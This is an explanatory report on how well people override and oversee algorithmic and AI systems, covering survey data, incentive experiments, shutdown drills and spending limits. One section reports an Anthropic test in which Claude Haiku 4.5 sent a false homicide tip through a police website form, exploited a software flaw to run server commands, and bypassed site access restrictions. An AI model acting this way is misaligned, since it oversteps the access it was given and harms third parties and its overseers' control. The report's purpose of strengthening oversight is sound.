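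The managers stocked both company-owned and independently owned stores, and overrode the model about equally often for each. In only 7% of overrides for company stores did the manager leave out a part that the model had recommended, compared with 37% for independent stores. Managers said that independent owners were more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy.

These downward overrides made the stocking decisions worse, because many of the parts left out would probably have sold. But the overrides did not necessarily leave the owners worse off. According to George Mason University, a car parts retailer typically sells through its stock only about once a year, so an owner who is short of cash may reasonably choose not to buy a part that might not sell for months.

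### Judges and college advisers

Research outside business shows that some people override algorithms better than others. American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial often see an algorithm's recommendation and often reject it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. It also reports that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that some judges outperformed the algorithm.

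To find out why, the researchers collected more details from case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless, any aggravating circumstances, and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details made a statistical model better at predicting the decisions of judges who outperformed the algorithm, but worse at predicting those of judges who did not. The better judges apparently made consistent use of facts that the algorithm lacked. A company that records the outcomes of overrides could look for similar differences among its managers and give more freedom to those whose overrides turn out well.

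*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studied college advisers who worked with an algorithm at Georgia State University. According to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm didn't have. Using extra context doesn't guarantee better decisions, and the 2026 paper also cites a case in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention.

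Still, experts with access to the person or the file have an advantage over laboratory participants like those in the Swiss experiment, who had only the information the algorithm used. *Discretion in the Loop* warns that experiments with online workers may make human oversight look worse than it is, because these workers often lack the knowledge of real decision-makers.

These field studies mostly concern older prediction tools, which produce a price, a risk score or a list of products. None involves a language model or an AI agent, so it is unclear whether managers would be better or worse at spotting errors in a chatbot's fluent advice. The studies also covered only overrides of single decisions and did not test whether anyone would notice a failing system and shut it down. The car parts retailer could stop its buyers from overriding the algorithm on mature products and still keep someone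 in charge who can suspend it.

### The reasons people give

Gibson reports that 97.2% of users in SAS's 2026 survey overrode AI recommendations in at least some cases. That figure would include someone who rejected one suggestion all year. According to Semafor, respondents' top reason for overriding AI was insufficient explanation, which they cited more than twice as often as wrong output. In South Africa, by contrast, the most common reason was inadequate context, named by 35.1%, while 21.1% named unsafe or inappropriate output.

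The emphasis on explanations may partly reflect the sample. According to Technical Review Middle East's *Trustworthy AI practices drive high ROI and business success*, the survey focused on banking, insurance, life sciences and the public sector, where organisations often have to justify their decisions to customers or regulators. A bank needs to be able to tell an applicant why it refused her loan, even if the refusal was correct, while a clothing chain doesn't have to explain the price of a coat.

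SAS presents overrides mainly as a loss of time, productivity and profit, but the published findings don't show how many of the overrides were right. SAS also stretches the 97% figure in its German press release by claiming in a headline that almost all employees distrust results they can't follow, which occasional overrides don't imply.

A missing explanation is a poor reason by itself to override the AI, because a recommendation can be correct without one. Under the break-even rule, a missing explanation matters if it raises the chance that the AI is wrong, or if the company needs an explanation even when the AI is right. It can also be a good reason to investigate before deciding. Better explanations of a system may not be what changes managers' behaviour. Zara's franchise managers began to follow the software more often when they could compare their own revenue with last year's, although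 this comparison didn't explain how the software chose its prices.

### Effort and incentives

People also fail to override when they should, because checking takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational for the employee. In their model, she accepts the AI's answer if

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(H) is the chance that she would be right if she worked out the answer herself. She loses λ from the effort of working it out, gains γ for a correct answer and loses β for a wrong one.

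Suppose a clerk would be right 88% of the time if she made the effort to decide for herself, and the AI is right 80% of the time. She gains €10 for a correct decision and loses €10 for a wrong one, so her extra accuracy is worth €1.60 per decision to her. If the effort costs her €2, she will accept the AI's answer even though she knows she is the better judge. If each mistake costs her company €1,000, her effort would have been worth €80 to the company. Telling her to trust the AI less wouldn't change her calculation, because she already knows how accurate it is.

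Holstein and colleagues tested a remedy with 180 people in the US, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and could accept that answer or choose one themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves. The last group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

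| Group | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Average number of pictures finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every picture | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI's confidence was low | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer. But many who could earn a bonus on every picture gamed the scheme by choosing to answer for themselves and then entering the AI's answer. They did this at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus, who had no money to gain by it and presumably just agreed with the AI. A company that rewards managers for overriding AI, or sets a target for override rates, could expect similar tricks.

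The targeted bonus seems more promising, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. Accuracy rose by one point overall and by about seven points on pictures that people usually identify better than the AI does. Holstein and colleagues report that both gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with only 60 people per group, effects as small as those they report would not normally be significant. The drop in reliance is large enough that it easily would be.

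The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 in the group without a bonus. A finance director who offered such a bonus for checking invoices would need to give clerks more time and use an AI system whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong.

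## What happens to human oversight when trust exceeds the ability to override?

When a company trusts an AI system beyond its ability to correct it, human oversight tends to become a formality. People still approve the system's decisions, but they lack the time, information or authority to catch the wrong ones. The number of companies in this position is uncertain. One small survey asked executives both whether they trust AI and whether they can stop it, and its results imply that 36% to 59% of them trust AI in critical work but can't routinely stop it.

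### Four combinations of trust and override capacity

A company's trust in an AI system can be high or low, and so can its ability to detect a failure, stop the system and carry on without it. The table shows the likely result of each combination, using a system that pays suppliers as an example.

| Trust | Override capacity | Likely result | What happens with the payment system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
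| High | High | Sound delegation | The system pays most invoices alone, and staff stop it soon after it starts to fail |
| High | Low | Unprotected delegation | The system pays most invoices alone, and an unpaid supplier is the first to notice a failure |
| Low | High | Unused AI | Clerks recheck every invoice, although the company could safely let the system pay the small ones |
| Low | Low | AI kept to trials | The system works on copies of old invoices and can't move money |

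Override capacity doesn't make high trust correct, but it limits what the company loses if its trust turns out to be misplaced.

Companies with either low-trust combination look alike from outside because they make little use of AI, but they need different remedies. A company with unused AI may only need good evidence that the system is accurate. A company that keeps AI to trials needs to build controls first, because acting on the same evidence without them would move it straight to unprotected delegation.

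Companies can also drift into unprotected delegation. Each month without an incident gives a finance director more reason to trust the system. Meanwhile, the clerk who knew how to pay invoices by hand retires, and the engineer who set up the stop button changes jobs. After two years, the director may trust the system most just when the company can no longer manage without it.

These predictions assume that trust leads to delegation, which isn't always true. In 451 Research's survey, the share of enterprises that automated financial transactions was about twice the share that fully trusted their own AI's predictions. A company that wants to cut costs may hand decisions to a system it doubts, and then it needs the ability to override that system even more.

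### Trust and stopping ability in the same companies

In 2026, the analyst firm HFS Research, with the IT services company TCS, surveyed 101 senior executives and technology leaders in North America. According to its report, *Turn AI trust from a leap of faith into a business discipline*, 59% trusted AI in business-critical workflows without constant human validation. The same share said they could quickly detect when AI was not performing as expected, but only 23% could routinely stop it from taking the wrong action.

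HFS Research gives only these totals, not how many of the leaders who trusted AI could also stop it. The share who trusted AI that they couldn't routinely stop was therefore between 36% and 59%. It was 36% (59% minus 23%) if every leader who could stop AI also trusted it, and 59% if none of them did.

| Combination | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share | Share if trust and stopping ability were unrelated |
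| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust AI and can stop it | 0% | 23% | 14% |
| Trust AI but can't stop it | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| Don't trust AI but can stop it | 0% | 23% | 9% |
| Neither trust AI nor can stop it | 18% | 41% | 32% |

Unprotected delegation would be the most common combination if the two answers were unrelated. But with only 101 respondents, the 36% could be off by ten points or more by chance.

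The wording probably makes the gap look larger than it is. A director who checks a sample of payments every Friday trusts AI "without constant human validation" but still monitors it. "Routinely" is also a strict test of stopping, since a company with a good stop button that it has never needed might answer no. Another of the report's figures is inconsistent. The report's text gives 35% as the share who consider their AI reliable enough to support the expected business outcomes, but its chart gives 46% for that statement and 35% for a different one.

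The detection figure may be too high. About 60% of the leaders' organisations tracked AI's accuracy and its uptime (the share of time it is running), but only 46% tracked its effect on business outcomes. Tracking uptime can show that a payment system has crashed, but not that it is paying the wrong people.

Other comparisons of trust and control combine answers from different people. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports that 94% of chief executives would tell their board about AI's influence, while 34% of data leaders are confident their AI agents could pass a basic audit. It adds that 25% of chief information officers can monitor all their agents in real time. The confident chief executives may work at the companies whose agents would pass the audit.

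### How approval becomes a formality

An approval is a formality if the approver would also have approved a wrong decision. This can happen even to a conscientious approver, because the better a system gets, the less her checking achieves. Suppose a finance director spends five minutes checking each of 600 invoices a month, or 50 hours in total. If the system errs on 1% of invoices, she can find at most six errors, or about one every eight hours. If the system improves and errs on only one invoice in 1,000, she will need more than 80 hours, on average, to find each error.

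An employee who reviews an AI system's invoice payments can reasonably check less as the system improves, and after a year she may spend two seconds on each invoice. If she handles 600 invoices a month and an update raises the error rate to 10%, she will probably approve most of the 60 wrong payments that month, and the company's records will show that a person reviewed every one.

A reviewer also needs to know why the system made its recommendation, or have some other way to check it. *Humans at the Helm of AI*, a report HFS Research produced with the technology services company Altimetrik, claims that most companies lack this. It draws on a 2026 survey of 505 executives at very large companies. According to its summary, 53% name human review as their primary way of governing AI, but only 18% can question the reasoning behind what they approve.

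Both figures sound more dramatic in the summary than they do alongside the survey questions. HFS asked for the top three mechanisms that organisations rely on to build trust in AI, and 53% included human review, while 48% included explainability tools. The 18% are those who said their leaders and teams have "clear visibility into how AI arrives at decisions". Another 26% said they receive explanations but rely heavily on experts to interpret them, which could work well if the experts are available. That leaves 32% who understand the output but not the reasoning, 18% who lack consistent visibility and 7% who often rely on decisions they don't fully understand.

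Even on this more careful reading, at least 35% of the executives (53% minus 18%) named human review among their main safeguards without reporting clear visibility into the AI's reasoning. Some of their reviews can still be useful. A clerk who phones a supplier about new bank details can catch a fraud without knowing how the system works. The lack of visibility matters more when a reviewer has nothing to check the AI's answer against, as with a recommendation to enter a new market.

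Reviewers may also lack authority. Of the 505 executives, 26% said that human judgement ultimately prevails when AI and people disagree, 30% said a joint review decides, and 29% said it depends on the function or process. The remaining 15% gave a more worrying answer, that AI's recommendation often carries more weight or wins by default. HFS Research concludes that three in four companies have no documented answer, but it didn't ask about documents, and "it depends on the process" might describe a detailed written policy.

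### Would data leaders approve decisions they can't examine?

Dayanand reports in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* that 72% of the 800 senior data executives in a Dataiku survey would approve critical decisions made by AI agents even when they couldn't review the rationale.

Both the number and the word "approve" are doubtful. Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* describes leaders who "would allow an AI agent to make a critical business decision" without an explanation. When an agent makes the decision, there may be no person taking the last step, as there is when someone approves it. As for the number, Dataiku's *94% of UAE Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates would trust an agent to make autonomous business decisions without explainability. Only 100 of the respondents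 were from that country.

Dayanand writes for a Dubai newspaper and may have applied the local figure to the whole sample. Dayanand also misreads at least one other result, writing that executives overestimate their agents' accuracy "by 68%", when 68% is the share of data leaders who believe that executives overestimate AI's accuracy (Dataiku, 2025). The worldwide share who would let an agent decide without an explanation could still be close to 72%, but the article isn't good evidence for that.

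The survey's other results are more reliable. In August 2025, The Harris Poll questioned 812 data leaders at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 19% always required agents to "show their work" before approval. The other 81% include people who ask for the reasoning on every large decision but not on small ones. And 52% had delayed or blocked an agent because they couldn't explain its decisions, so many of them do use their power to refuse.

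Most of them (74%) would also return to human-managed processes if AI's error rate went above 6%. That is a sensible rule, but a company can follow it only if it measures the error rate and still employs people who can do the work.

According to IT Brief UK's *British data leaders most willing to bet jobs on AI decisions* (2025), 85% of the 102 British respondents would stake their job on a decision by an AI agent, while 9% of the same group could confidently trace every AI decision for a regulator. So at least 76% would stake their job without being able to confidently trace every decision. Tracing every decision is a demanding standard, and respondents risk nothing by saying they would stake their job. But a company that can't trace its AI's decisions will struggle to repair them after a failure.

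### Zillow's house purchases

People often cite Zillow, an American property company, as an example of managers trusting an algorithm too much. Its home-buying business used software to estimate what houses would sell for, then bought, repaired and resold them. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November, Zillow told shareholders that it was writing down the value of its homes by $304 million, closing the home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its staff.

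Accounts of Zillow's failed home-buying business often say that managers had stopped pricing staff from correcting the algorithm. Zillow itself blamed the failure on house prices being much harder to forecast than it had expected, and did not mention such a ban. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that Zillow had deliberately offered more for homes than its algorithm and analysts estimated they were worth, to catch up with a competitor. If so, people caused part of the error by adjusting prices in the wrong direction. The case is therefore weak evidence that more freedom to override the algorithm would have saved the business.

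The Zillow case is better evidence about slow detection. A company finds out whether it overpaid for a house only when it tries to sell, often months later. Zillow was buying more than three homes for every one it sold, so it knew the outcome of only a minority of its recent decisions. It could stop making offers at any time, but it would still own the thousands of houses it had already bought.

### A false tip to the police

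An incident at the AI company Anthropic also shows how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case.

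The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. Most of the delay therefore came before the discovery, and Anthropic told the police at most 19 days after it.

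The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, not because of Anthropic's oversight. The police found it in the site's records. If an investigator had followed up the tip in July, Anthropic couldn't have warned her for at least two months.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or reached data that a website had restricted to people with a token or a paid account. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and described most of them as forms of persistence, in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

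*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, notifying the government agencies involved, and starting to change the model's training. Removing access was a sensible first step because it works even if the new training doesn't. But neither that nor a stop button would have recalled the tip. To prevent a harmful submission, a company needs a way to block the form before it is sent, such as requiring a person to approve it.

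This happened during testing at an AI developer, so it can't show how quickly an ordinary business would notice something similar. But even Anthropic, with its unusual expertise in its own models, took more than two months to notice.

### Can human oversight do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that a weak approval step can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight that such policies expect of them. Yet the policies make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, because a person is officially in charge of it.

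The same could happen in a company. Suppose a board refuses to let software reject job applicants, but agrees once a recruiter has to approve each rejection. If she approves 300 a day, she can spend about a minute and a half on each, which does little to protect applicants. The board would not have allowed the software without the approval step, so adding that step has increased the harm.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened. The recruiter's name is on every rejection, so an investigator might start with her rather than with whoever assigned her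 300 applications a day.

Surveys give some support to this worry, although they mostly cover senior people. Two-thirds of the technology chiefs in IBM's survey were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. In Dataiku's survey, chief information and data officers were more likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI (56%) than credited for gains (46%). Neither survey covered the clerks and recruiters who approve individual decisions and have less power to defend themselves.

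Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from badly designed oversight. Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: power to intervene, knowledge, self-control and motivation. The recruiter doesn't meet them. The car parts buyers and the better judges described earlier give this reply some support, because they improved on an algorithm when they had information that it lacked.

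But the reply is partly true by definition. If a reviewer counts as effective only when she meets all four conditions, then any reviewer who fails must have missed at least one. A company could learn more by giving some reviewers twice as much time, or access to the applicant's file, and counting how many more errors they catch.

The workshops in which people checked an AI system's grading suggest what to vary. The researchers told participants that university rules required a human check, the kind of duty Green criticises. Participants were more positive about looking for the system's known weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases than about checking every answer. A recruiter might read 20 borderline applications properly instead of glancing at all 300. She would then miss any mistakes among the clear-cut rejections, so somebody would also need to check a random sample of them.

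A second reviewer can help if she judges independently. If each of two people catches 40% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 64%, because the second finds 40% of the 60% that the first missed. But if the second knows the first approved a decision, and trusts her, the total may stay near 40%. Workshop participants wanted to discuss cases with other reviewers. That might help them learn, but a company shouldn't count two people who decide together as two independent checks.

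Green wants public agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the planned oversight is likely to work. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. His approach would suit companies too. Until a company has tested its reviewers, it should keep requiring human approval for decisions that are hard to reverse, but not treat that approval as a reason to give the AI system more authority.

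### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

A company can use fake invoices to test its reviewers as well as its shutdown procedure. Suppose a finance director adds 20 wrong invoices to the queue over a month, with a safeguard against paying them, and her clerks catch eight. Their catch rate is 40%, but with so few invoices the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The result helps her interpret a low override rate. She also needs someone else to check a random sample of real approvals, since the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

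Such checks are less common than the reviews they would test. In HFS Research's survey of 505 executives, 28% named regular validation and bias audits among their top three ways to build trust in AI, about half the share that named human review. An audit mainly measures a problem, which the company still has to fix.

Rewards have the most rigorous evidence, from the randomised picture-recognition experiment described earlier. The results were mixed, which is a reason not to pay clerks to override. It is more promising to stop punishing them for overriding.

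A clerk applies the break-even rule to the consequences for herself rather than for the company. For a $40,000 payment to new bank details, the company would want her to hold the money if the chance of fraud was above about one in 800. But if her manager complains when she holds a valid payment, and she considers that complaint half as bad as missing a fraud, she will hold a payment only if she thinks the chance of fraud is above one in three. The company could bring her threshold much closer to its own by judging her on what she knew at the time instead of on whether the payment turned out to be valid. This follows from the arithmetic, but the experiment on bonuses didn't test it.

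Another remedy is to limit an AI system's authority according to how fast the company has shown it can stop it. If B is the largest loss the company will accept and T is the number of minutes from the start of a failure until the system stops, the system should be able to spend at most

B/T per minute

Suppose the finance director will accept a loss of $20,000, and a drill shows that her staff need 50 minutes to notice a fault and stop the payment system. She should let the system pay out no more than $400 a minute without approval. Even if every payment is wrong and she recovers nothing, she will lose no more than $20,000. If practice reduces the time to 10 minutes, she can raise the limit to $2,000 a minute. A single $40,000 payment would still need approval however fast her staff are, because it exceeds the loss she will accept.

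This gives a company a reason to run shutdown drills, since it can give the system more authority if staff can stop it faster. The drills also need to be accurate. If staff expect the drill and take twice as long to stop the system in a real failure, the director could lose $40,000. HFS Research similarly advises companies to prove that their controls work before they expand what AI may do, but it offers no evidence that companies that do this lose less. The case for both drills and spending limits rests on reasoning and on past failures such as Knight Capital's.

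Naming an owner is easier, and probably achieves less by itself. None of the 505 executives in HFS Research's other survey said their organisation lacked a clear owner for AI strategy and outcomes. Yet 80% said it was unclear who was responsible when an AI partner, such as an outside supplier, made a wrong decision. Naming an owner for AI in general doesn't settle who may stop a particular supplier's agent outside working hours, so each system needs its own owner with the power to stop it.

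IBM found that organisations with built-in controls had fewer AI incidents. This is the only result here that connects control to outcomes across many companies, and it is a correlation. The organisations with built-in controls also had 18% higher operating margins, and better control of AI agents probably explains little of that difference. They were probably richer or better run to begin with, and might have had fewer incidents anyway.

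Stopping an AI system quickly would not undo all of the damage either. In IBM's survey, 37% of severe incidents exposed data, or about three incidents a year at the average organisation.

A company with many agents could test built-in controls by adding them first to a randomly chosen half of its agents, then comparing incidents and losses between the two halves over the next six months. It would have to count incidents the same way in both halves, because otherwise the agents with better monitoring would seem to fail more often.
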